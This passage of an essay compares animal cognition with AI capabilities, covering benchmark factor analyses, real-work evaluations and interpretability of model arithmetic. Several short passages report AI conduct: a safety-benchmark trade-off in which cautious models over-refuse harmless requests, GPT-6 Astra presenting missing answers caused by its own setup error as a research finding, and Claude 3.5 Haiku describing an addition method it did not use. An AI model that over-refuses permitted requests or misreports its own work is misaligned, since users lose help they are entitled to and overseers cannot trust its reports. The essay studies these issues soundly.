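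The difference was therefore in performance, and practice is enough to explain it. Ayumu may still have used a different mechanism from the trained students who reached the same scores, but these experiments give no reason to think so. They also undercut Matsuzawa's idea, in Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*, that our ancestors gave up this sort of memory in exchange for abilities such as language. Our ancestors can't have given up much of this memory if a few months of practice can bring it out.

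Estimates of chimpanzees' working memory vary widely. Read, Manrique and Walker (2021), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, put it at about two items, compared with the traditional figure of seven for humans. In one test, chimpanzees searched a set of boxes for food and had to remember which they had already tried. The best performers remembered at least four, and one remembered more than seven, according to The Conversation's *Chimpanzees’ working memory is remarkably similar to our own*. Some errors in numeral tests aren't failures of memory. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* reports that chimpanzees did worse with more numerals even when the numerals stayed in view.

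### Did crows and apes arrive at the same solution?

Crows and apes last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago, yet both use tools, learn from others and recognise individuals. Many researchers explain this by convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits, as birds and bats did with wings. On this view, very different brains can produce much the same general intelligence.

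The best evidence that the similarity goes deeper than behaviour comes from the brain. A mammal's cortex has layers, while the corresponding part of a bird's brain is mostly dense clusters of cells. Yet Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, describe the circuits and molecules behind working memory in crows and primates as a remarkable case of convergence. If the same mechanism evolved twice, it may be one of only a few that work.

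Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, disagree. They accept that distantly related species often behave in similar ways, but think the mechanisms will differ, because each nervous system evolved to guide a particular body with particular senses. Macphail wanted to control for differences in eyesight and movement before comparing intelligence. Barton and Barrett consider this a mistake, because they think an animal's ways of sensing and moving are an inseparable part of its cognition.

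They argue that the brain has no clear border between seeing and thinking, since areas of the cortex that process vision also take part in attention, working memory and handling numbers. They also cite babies who take the same test as the tamarins, in which an object moves from hiding place A to hiding place B. A baby who wrongly reaches for A may get it right with weights on its arms, or if someone stands it up. If the test measured only the baby's idea of the object, weights or posture shouldn't matter.

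Another possible interpretation of the baby experiments is that the baby knows where the object is but can't stop repeating a reach it has just practised, and the weights break the habit. The baby's body would then affect whether it can show what it knows, which is what Macphail meant by a contextual variable. The results are strong evidence against treating the test as a direct measure of what a baby knows, but weaker evidence against the distinction between knowing and moving.

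The octopus is Barton and Barrett's best case. Its ancestors separated from ours before either line had a complex brain. Researchers who believe in convergence point to its flexible behaviour and problem solving, but it evolved these abilities by a different path. Unlike large-brained mammals and birds, octopuses and their relatives mostly live alone and die young, and brain size has no clear connection with social life across their species. They also control their bodies very differently. But octopuses can use what they learned with one arm to guide another, so at least some of their knowledge isn't tied to the arm they learned it with. This is only a small step towards the portable intelligence that Barton and Barrett reject, because an octopus's arms are all much alike.

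The bees show convergence in outcome but probably not in mechanism. A bee that learns by squeezing through a gap behind another bee fits Barton and Barrett's account well, since what it learns depends on how it moves. But associative learning occurs throughout the animal kingdom, and if it explains the result, the bees' learning isn't peculiar to their kind of body either.

Chimpanzees failed a task of the same type as the jays' in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task* and looked for rewards by location instead. This counts against convergence in what should be its strongest case, since jays belong to the crow family. The chimpanzees' failure is easier to explain if the jays' memory is an adaptation to storing food, which chimpanzees don't do. The role of the hippocampus fits neither view very well, because birds and mammals share it and probably inherited it from their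 common ancestor rather than evolving it separately.

Ayumu's performance is weak evidence about convergence, because chimpanzees and humans are close relatives. Similar results may come from similar brains, and from eyes and hands that suit the same touchscreen. But his case does show that working memory, a category taken from human psychology, can be usefully applied to another species, at least one so much like us.

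Part of the disagreement is about how closely to compare animals. Bird and bat wings are alike in how they produce lift but differ in what they are made of. Researchers could compare crows and apes more precisely by checking whether they make the same mistakes, reach the same limits and apply what they learn to the same new problems. Sol and colleagues report that pigeons, for example, seem to use mental processes similar to those of crows, but learn more slowly and are worse at applying what they have learned elsewhere.

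### Tests that start from people

Barton and Barrett think that the case for convergence looks stronger than it is because researchers mostly look for human abilities. Researchers have asked whether crows are "feathered apes", but never whether apes are like crows. They have also asked whether octopuses understand what others are thinking, an odd first question about a mostly solitary animal. If researchers only test for abilities that humans have, they can find that an animal has more or less of them, but not that it has different ones. Even researchers who reject the ladder of nature then end up ranking animals on it.

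Gogola and colleagues add that this bias is partly practical, because much research is done for medical purposes and modern laboratory tools exist for only a few species. Assumptions can also take the place of tests. For example, nobody has rigorously tested whether ferrets recognise themselves in a mirror, though many people assume they wouldn't.

Von Uexküll's approach would start from what the animal already does, as the jay experiment did. But the better a test suits one species, the less useful it is for comparing that species with others. Hiding worms and peanuts comes naturally to a jay, but a chimpanzee that fails a similar test may have a poor memory or may just have no use for the task.

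## Do AI systems' test scores reveal one general ability?

Developers build a large language model by training a neural network to predict text, then training it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. They compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as mathematics problems, science questions or programming exercises. If you treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a test, you can look for a positive manifold and a general factor as psychologists do.

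AI models' test scores show a positive manifold. In *Benchmark correlations*, the research group Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, well above the average of 0.45 to 0.50 between tests taken by humans. The correlation was only slightly lower between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), than between benchmarks of the same kind (0.79).

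### An unusual population

Developers design AI models to beat the previous year's models, whereas nobody designs people to beat earlier test-takers. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that later models therefore do better than earlier ones on every kind of test. Models also learn from much the same internet text, and developers work to raise their models' scores on popular benchmarks.

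Any of these could produce correlations without a general ability. Mixing old and new models can make unrelated tests correlate, just as mixing people who went to school with people who didn't would. One of Epoch AI's benchmarks has scores for models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Many models on public leaderboards are also closely related, because anyone can download a free model, train it a little more or merge it with another, and submit the result. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) use the term pseudo-replication for counting such models as if they were independent cases. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from one such leaderboard and kept 591 after removing near-copies. Their results were much the same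 when they used looser rules that kept 1,599 or 2,415.

Models don't get tired, so a benchmark can have thousands of questions, which makes its scores more reliable. The median reliability of Ilić and Gignac's tests was 0.97. Unreliable tests make correlations look smaller, so this may explain part of why scores correlate more strongly among models than among people. It doesn't explain all of the difference, because the six shortest tests still correlated at 0.63.

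### Three factors, one or eight

The first large analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found several abilities. It used the scores of 29 early models on 27 tasks. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, and three factors described them best: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which is the basic skill of predicting the next piece of text. Comprehension and language modelling each accounted for 31 to 33% of the variance, and reasoning for 17%. Larger models did better on all three. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50).

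Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the three-factor solution fitted poorly, with almost as many tasks as models in the data. The factors also correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, so there could be a general factor above them, as in Carroll's account of human abilities.

Ilić and Gignac found one dominant factor instead. Their 12 tests covered general knowledge, reading, mathematics and common sense, and correlated with one another at 0.73 on average. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. The researchers had expected four group factors beneath it but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading. The battery was narrow, with no spatial tests. Its three knowledge scores correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so practically the same test was counted three times, which makes a general factor look stronger.

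Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai had argued that language models may show achievement rather than intelligence because they have trained on material similar to the tests, like the students who practised repeating digits. Ilić and Gignac leave open which of the two the factor reflects, and their data couldn't have settled it, because a model that works out an answer gets the same mark as one that has seen the question before.

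A third analysis, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), covered 60 models and 44 benchmarks and produced eight factors. That number depends partly on the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues kept every component that accounted for more variance than a single test does. A stricter method, parallel analysis, keeps a component only if it accounts for more variance than nearly all the matching components in random datasets of the same size.

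The choice of rule changes the result for Krakauer's data, which cover nine models on six benchmarks. The second component was worth 1.49 tests, so the first rule would keep it. But random scores for nine models can easily produce a second component that large, and 5% of the time it is worth more than 1.92 tests. Parallel analysis therefore gives one factor, while the looser first rule gives two.

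### Removing the effect of release date

Krakauer tabulated published scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025, but more than half of the table was empty. Only 19 models had scores on all five main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. For those 19, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. If the benchmarks were unrelated, that share would rarely exceed about 41%.

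To see how much of this came from newer models being better at everything, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model scored above or below the line. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variance, and all ten correlations remained positive, averaging 0.71. So models that score well on one benchmark compared with others of their time tend to do so on the other benchmarks too.

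The paper describes a decline in the general factor. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and for 80% among seven models from the following six months. The share then fell to 64% with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The 64% figure comes from only four models. With so few models, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance on average even if the four tests were completely unrelated. The 64% is therefore not evidence of a decline or of anything else. Krakauer says that the result can't be confirmed statistically.

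The fall between the first two periods is better evidence. On all five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer attributes this to developers specialising, for example by training some models heavily on code. But average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, and as models approach full marks on the easier benchmarks, small errors affect their ranking more and correlations shrink. With all the models pooled, the first component's share on the four benchmarks never fell below 90%.

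Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, because after its removal seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. That negative average is mostly a product of the arithmetic. If five benchmarks count about equally in a component, removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero, so the remainders will correlate at about −0.25 on average whatever the models are like. The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school mathematics with programming (0.53), which suggests group factors like those in human test batteries.

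*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used more and newer data, from a leaderboard whose operator runs every test itself. On 6 July 2026, the leaderboard had complete scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 entries, some of which were the same model with different settings. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, and parallel analysis kept only one factor.

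Zhu then extracted three factors anyway, to see how far the first one dominated. It accounted for 74.5% of the variance the three explained together, and 59.6% after Zhu removed the effect of release date, though the true drop could be anywhere from zero to 33 points. Zhu also warns against treating the effect of time as noise, since newer models really are better. Removing it shows whether models of the same age differ in a general way, but can't show whether progress from one year to the next came from one ability or many.

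In another test, Zhu hid the scores on one benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, a model's average on the others accounted for 77% of the differences in scores, and the three factors accounted for 81%. This small advantage reversed with a different family of prediction methods. A single number captures most of the differences between these models, but probably not all of them.

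### Is the general factor just size?

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Larger models usually do better at most tasks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that ordinary factor analysis, which was designed for people, leads researchers to mistake size for ability. Kearns applied this method to a public leaderboard and found a single dominant factor that closely followed size. According to Zhu, subtracting the score expected for each model's size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

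Kearns proposes a different statistical model, in which an AI system's size raises several abilities, and those abilities, plus measurement error, produce the scores. After accounting for complexity, this model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than methods that ignore measurement error.

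The remaining correlation of 0.48 is about the human average, so much of the positive manifold survives. It is also unclear whether size should be subtracted at all. Brain volume correlates with the general factor in people, but few would say that psychologists should remove its effect before looking for a general ability. If size raises a general ability, subtracting size removes part of that ability. But a larger network may simply have room to store more of its training data, which would improve many separate skills at once. Size accounted for only 29% of the differences in the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's sample, so other things must matter too.

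Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures using answers to individual questions from over 4,000 entries on six benchmarks. They preferred a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, this structure identified the correct one 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a general factor alone. Six unrelated factors identified correct answers equally well but reproduced the correlations between questions less accurately.

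The general factor rose steadily with model size. Most of the separate factors did not, though the one for a test of general knowledge did. When the models were ranked by the general factor, about 90% of those in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% kept its place in that group. The general factor is therefore useful for sorting models roughly, but it is a poor way to pick the very best.

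### One ability, or many paid for separately

Models can do well on many benchmarks without having a general ability if developers improve each skill separately. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines this possibility using benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. It estimated missing scores from the five most similar models. The first principal component gave every benchmark a positive weight and accounted for about half of the variance. If there were 20 or more benchmarks, that implies an average correlation between them of just under 0.5. The true figure may be lower, because estimating missing scores from similar models tends to strengthen existing patterns.

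The second component was barely larger than chance would produce. It gave positive weights to benchmarks that test operating a computer or carrying out long tasks, and negative weights to benchmarks that test video understanding or the hardest mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all made by OpenAI.

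On what Epoch AI calls the deep reading, a single ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so anything a developer does to raise it improves performance on all of them. On the contingent reading, there are many abilities that each require their own work, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that have them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same either way, just as theories of general ability, sampling and mutualism fit human test scores about equally well.

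The history of AI has examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo, a program that played go better than any human, could do nothing else. But early language models, trained only to predict a fairly random selection of text from the web, beat specialised programs at many language tasks without being trained for those tasks.

Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and long tasks and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which may be stronger evidence, since that spending would be odd if improving one skill improved them all. But as Epoch AI notes, that training might also help with other tasks. A faint second component is also compatible with a general ability, since people can have a general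 ability and still be better at words than at shapes.

If AI systems have one general ability, progress in a field with plenty of training material should carry over to fields with little. If they have many separate abilities, models will keep improving in every field only as long as developers can pay for work on each one.

### Tests that nobody trains for

Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that wasn't part of models' training and checking whether scores on it correlate with the first component. If developers work on each ability separately, a skill that none of them has worked on shouldn't improve along with the others.

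Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *CogBattery*. They gave 54 freely available models written versions of 13 tasks that psychologists devised for people, such as repeating digits, ignoring a distracting word or betting on whether an answer is right. The first component correlated with model size but accounted for only 39% of the variance, which implies an average correlation between tasks of 0.34 at most. That is less than half the usual average between AI benchmarks and lower than the average between tests taken by people.

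This favours the contingent reading, but some of the tasks were poor measures. In the betting task, 37 of the 54 models always placed the same bet, so the results couldn't distinguish most of the models or correlate strongly with anything. The models' scores also didn't follow the human pattern. Hou and colleagues grouped the tasks as psychologists do, into categories such as working memory and self-control, and these groups predicted scores no better than random groups of the same size.

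A strong factor is much weaker evidence of general ability when the tests cover only a narrow field. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that the first component accounted for 95% of the variance in ten models' scores on 23 cybersecurity tasks, which would be remarkable if the tasks had been more varied. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance in 83 models' creativity scores across six domains. The factor still accounted for 76.8% after the researchers removed the effect of reasoning ability, so it isn't only reasoning ability. It could still reflect the models' size or release date, because adjusting for reasoning scores doesn't fully remove the effects of either.

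Newer or larger models don't simply score higher on every safety test. According to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), one factor explained only 47% of the variance in 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks, and three factors fitted much better. Tests of refusing harmful requests were at one end of the first factor, and a test of accepting harmless requests that sound harmful was at the other. A cautious model does well on the first kind and badly on the second, so developers have to choose how cautious to make it. These tests measure how a model behaves more than what it can do, so the results aren't evidence against a general ability.

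### Abilities that factor analysis can't find

The ADeLe Team, who describe models by 18 abilities chosen in advance, think factor analysis is the wrong tool for AI. It can't detect an ability that nearly all models in a generation have, or nearly all lack. Human abilities vary in much the same way from decade to decade, but the population of AI models changes every few months. The team attribute the disagreement about how many factors there are to these rapid changes and to narrow sets of benchmarks.

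They also think it inconsistent to say that models have one to three abilities and yet are strangely uneven, brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. But both can be true, because if every model is better at chemistry than at simple visual puzzles, models as a group are uneven compared with people, yet a single scale may still rank them against one another.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, compared AI models with groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people get nearly everything right on some abstract puzzles and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse. A single scale of ability cannot place people both above and below the same models. A statistical model with four abilities (abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, long practical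 tasks and older question-answering tests) predicted scores withheld from it far better than one with a single ability.

By the end of August 2026, the best models were ahead of every human group in scientific knowledge but behind experts in abstract reasoning. The details are uncertain because only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the analysts had to make assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average adults at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently. But the main reason for using more than one scale doesn't depend on the assumptions, because it is visible in the raw scores.

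### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could test whether models have one ability or many by copying a model, training each copy in a different subject, and seeing which other subjects it improves in.

Researchers could test for a general ability by making five copies of one model. Four would each get extra training in a different field, such as contract law, chess, organic chemistry or programming, and the fifth would get the same amount of ordinary training for comparison. All five would then take a broad battery of unpublished tests. If there is one ability and the training raises it, the copy that studied law should also get better at chemistry. Its gains, measured in standard deviations, should be proportional to the tests' loadings on that ability, so its score should rise one and a half times as much on a test with a loading of 0.9 as on one with a loading of 0.6. If the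 abilities are separate, each copy should improve only in its own field. The result could well be in between, and it would then be useful to measure how much of the improvement carries over to other fields.

Existing data contain hints of separate abilities. Burnell and colleagues found that models with instruction training were better at reasoning but worse at language modelling. Hardy and colleagues found that, after controlling for the general factor, models set up for chat were better at following instructions but worse at a loosely defined kind of reasoning. However, the training wasn't randomly assigned, and the developers who chose it may have differed in other ways.

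If training a model on one subject lowered its scores in others, that wouldn't rule out a general ability, because the training can overwrite some of what the model had learned about those subjects. If a model improved at chemistry after training on law, it might only have learned to check its answers. Researchers could test for this by comparing it with a copy that practised checking answers on material from no particular field.

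The hardest part is choosing fields that are unrelated for the model. Outsiders rarely know what text a commercial model was trained on, as Epoch AI points out, so they can't tell which tests are new to it. Researchers could train their own models from scratch on text they chose, but most could afford only small models, and large ones might transfer more from one field to another.

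## Do AI systems solve problems the way people do?

People's test scores and AI models' scores both show a general factor, but that doesn't mean people and models find the same things hard. Equal scores, like those of Ayumu and the trained students, don't mean that two minds work the same way either. To find differences in mechanism, researchers have to look inside a model, or find mistakes that one mechanism would produce and another wouldn't.

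### Moravec's observation

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but very hard to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. He thought evolution explained this. Our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to become good at seeing and moving, so both feel effortless even though they take an enormous amount of computation. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because we are not well equipped for it.

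The pattern was still clear in early 2026. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, although a model had already reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In one test, 42 of 53 models advised walking to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

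Models have improved quickly since then. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 27.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. On 96% of the levels, the model used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline.

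But GPT-6 Astra also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and only 29.8% on RoboDojo. Percentages from different benchmarks aren't strictly comparable, but a mathematician who could solve those problems would have little trouble picking up objects. Moravec's observation therefore still holds for handling objects, though less strongly than a year ago.

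His explanation fits language models less well, because reading a clock and planning a trip to a car wash, which they fail at, are not ancient skills. A simpler explanation for these failures is that people seldom write down what is obvious to them, so text contains few examples of it.

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, thinks the remaining gaps are mostly in taste and judgment. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he describes asking Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model covered 35 major works with no major errors that Mollick could find, but its first version was a joyless website with tests and its second was a children's game with bells to ring. It fixed each problem in minutes, but only after he complained. Mollick admits that he can't always tell whether the model has bad taste or the request was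 vague.

### Ten abilities and three clinical tests

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI systems with people on ten abilities taken from Carroll's model and its successors. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, with full marks for matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but no points for storing new long-term memories.

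The closest human case to a language model's memory is severe amnesia. After an operation in 1953 that removed much of his hippocampus, Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of events, yet he scored 112 on an intelligence test. His amnesia came from brain damage, whereas a language model's parameters normally stop changing when training ends. The model can use what it read yesterday only if the text, or a note about it, is in its input again. Developers let models keep notes, which can bring their performance closer to a person's without giving them the human kind of memory.

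The total of 57 depends on weighting all ten abilities equally. An ordinary intelligence test would hardly detect GPT-5's worst weakness, storing memories, because psychologists choose tests on which people differ, and nearly every healthy adult can store memories.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave ten models three tests that psychologists use to examine particular mental functions, often in patients. The first was a set of puzzles like Raven's matrices. In the second, the test-taker sorts cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and has to notice from the feedback when the rule changes. In the third, the test-taker searches for tokens hidden in boxes. A token never reappears in a box that has already held it, so a good searcher keeps track of which boxes are still worth opening.

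The score for the box test is the share of tokens found multiplied by the share of guesses that weren't avoidable mistakes. Someone who finds 6 of 8 tokens and wastes 5 of 25 guesses gets 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Eleven people averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves. The models always had the record, because they keep nothing from one turn to the next. Several models still scored close to zero on the hardest version with pictures.

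When Haznitrama and colleagues added text describing what the picture already showed, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99. They conclude that people struggle to remember, while models struggle to use information they already have. The jump could also mean that GPT-5 misread the pictures and reasoned well enough once it knew what was in them. The errors partly support both explanations, since the weaker models often chose boxes that didn't exist, while the stronger ones mostly lost track of which boxes were used up.

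On the text versions of all three tests, the best models matched or beat the people. On the matrix puzzles, people got 81% right with pictures and 43 or 44% with strings of symbols, but the models did better with symbols. The 81% figure comes from an earlier study, and only nine people took each text version, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The models are about a year old or more, and newer ones may read pictures better. Still, a test that measures reasoning in people can partly measure vision in a model, which is the problem Macphail raised about fish and rats.

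### Uneven results at work

In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that, without help, the company's AI agents completed 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved launching the training, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Across all tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46%, up from 23% in March.

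These numbers show that agents do better on some tasks than others, but not that their strengths differ from people's. People probably also find it easier to watch a training run than to write that code. Staff also choose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed as the models improved (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, from the Russian technology site iXBT, 2026).

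Epoch AI grades models on its own staff's work, so it can compare them with a human standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to settle for their first attempt, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

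*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. A tired researcher might also set the limit too low, but a competent one would suspect the setup before reporting the result as a finding.

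AI systems are uneven in a different way on freelance jobs. The best model completed 41.3% of 240 real jobs to a professional standard in November 2026, up from 2.5% a year earlier, according to the Dutch site Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af*. Models did best at sound effects, logos, reports and organising data, and worst at jobs where many files had to fit together, such as a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side.

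An average score doesn't show which tasks a system fails. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, point out that two systems can have the same average when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They propose plotting success against difficulty, measured by the resources a task requires. A general system would then succeed at nearly everything up to some level of difficulty and fail above it. This is a useful way to describe one system, but the order of difficulty depends on who is doing the task. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes a person many minutes and a calculator almost no time, so the calculator's successes look erratic when tasks are ranked by human effort.

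In mathematics, AI results look more like human ones than many people expected. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that among the 300 most-discussed open problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. A counterexample refutes a general claim with a single case, and a computer might find one by checking millions of cases without any deeper idea. If AI systems relied mainly on that kind of search, we would expect counterexamples to make up most of their results.

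Finished proofs by AI systems and people will look alike because a proof has to follow the same logical rules whoever finds it. This is true even if one proof took a mathematician ten years of thought and the other took a model thousands of failed attempts. Some of the AI results were also joint work with people. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models in November 2026.

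### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, answers simple sums. They built a more readable copy of the network out of features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They drew a diagram of which features strengthened which others on the way to an answer. To test such diagrams, they suppressed or swapped features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as expected.

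At school, most people learn to add 36 and 59 from the right. Six and nine make 15, so you write 5 and carry 1, and then 3 + 5 + 1 makes 9. The model has two routes that run in parallel:

- One route works with rough sizes. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for a total of about 92.
- The other route looks only at the last digits. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to a feature for "ends in 5".

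The model then combines the two. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart (85, 95, 105), and the one nearest to 92 is 95. This works whenever the rough estimate is off by less than 5. The model doesn't have to carry anything, because the estimate already includes the effect of the carry.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. The model had learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but had learned to add by being trained to predict the right answer, so its explanation is poor evidence of how it adds.

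Like the model, people can give wrong explanations of their own behavior. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right more often than any other. When asked why, the shoppers talked about quality, and none mentioned position.

Even the two routes have a partial human parallel. In 1999 Stanislas Dehaene, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues taught sums to people who spoke both Russian and English. The subjects were slower at exact sums in the language they hadn't trained in, but no slower at estimating. People therefore seem to have separate ways of getting exact and approximate answers, though the study doesn't show that they combine the two as the model does.

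Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers partly as positions on circles. On a dial marked 0 to 9, turning the pointer from 0 by 6 marks and then by 9 leaves it at 5, the last digit of 15.

The Anthropic researchers got a satisfying picture of how the model worked for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their readable copy of the model leaves out part of what the original does. In the study, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered without first writing out its working. A model that does can carry the 1 on the page, as a child does, or write a short program, so the same network can use different methods depending on how people set it up.

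### Do networks and brains represent things alike?

To compare a network with a brain, researchers show both the same pictures or sentences. They record the activity of the network's units and of brain cells or small brain regions, and fit a formula that predicts the brain activity from the network activity. Then they test the formula on pictures or sentences they left out of the fitting. Another method is to check whether items that produce similar activity in one also do so in the other.

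In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared artificial neural networks with the brains of monkeys. Networks better at recognising objects also better predicted the activity of the monkeys' brain cells, even though nobody had trained them to resemble a brain. The best network accounted for about half of the predictable variation in a high-level visual area. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found something similar for language in 2021. Among 43 language models, those better at predicting the next word also better predicted people's brain activity, and on one set of brain scans the best model accounted for nearly all of the predictable variation.

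In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggest that AI systems should converge on the same description of the world as they improve, because they all learn from the same world. Their evidence is that better language models group things more like vision models do, even though language models learned from text and vision models from pictures. But the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is a lot.

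The brain results may also be weaker than they look. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined three sets of data that Schrimpf's team had used. Brain activity changes slowly, so a formula can do well simply because neighbouring moments of a recording fall on both sides of the split between fitting and testing. With such a split, a simple measure of closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did. For untrained models, sentence length and position in the passage explained the apparent match. This doesn't remove all the evidence, but it makes the claim of "nearly all" hard to believe.

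Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023) took a natural image or sound and generated another that produced almost the same activity in a late stage of a neural network. People often couldn't recognise the generated version at all. A network can therefore predict many brain responses to ordinary pictures and still be insensitive to differences that matter to us.

Robert Geirhos and colleagues found a related difference in 2019 by giving pictures of one object the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People identified the object by its shape 96% of the time, while a standard network did so 22% of the time. In 2023 a much larger network at Google reached 87%, so changing how networks are built and trained can remove some of the difference in performance. We would need further tests to show that such a network recognises a cat by the same steps as we do.

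The case for some convergence is good, especially in vision. However, two systems with similar representations keep much of the same information but could still use it differently.

### What training on human text does

There is strong reason to expect language models to perform like people, because developers train them to predict what people wrote, including their mistakes. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave models arguments such as "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers". The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. Like people, the models accepted invalid arguments more often when the conclusions were believable. Training on human text probably shapes models' moral judgments as well.

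Predicting what people write is a different task from being a person. A language model has to continue a physicist's lecture and a child's letter equally well, which no single writer can do. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse than even fairly small language models at guessing the next piece of a text. Training therefore rewards a skill that people are bad at and never had to learn.

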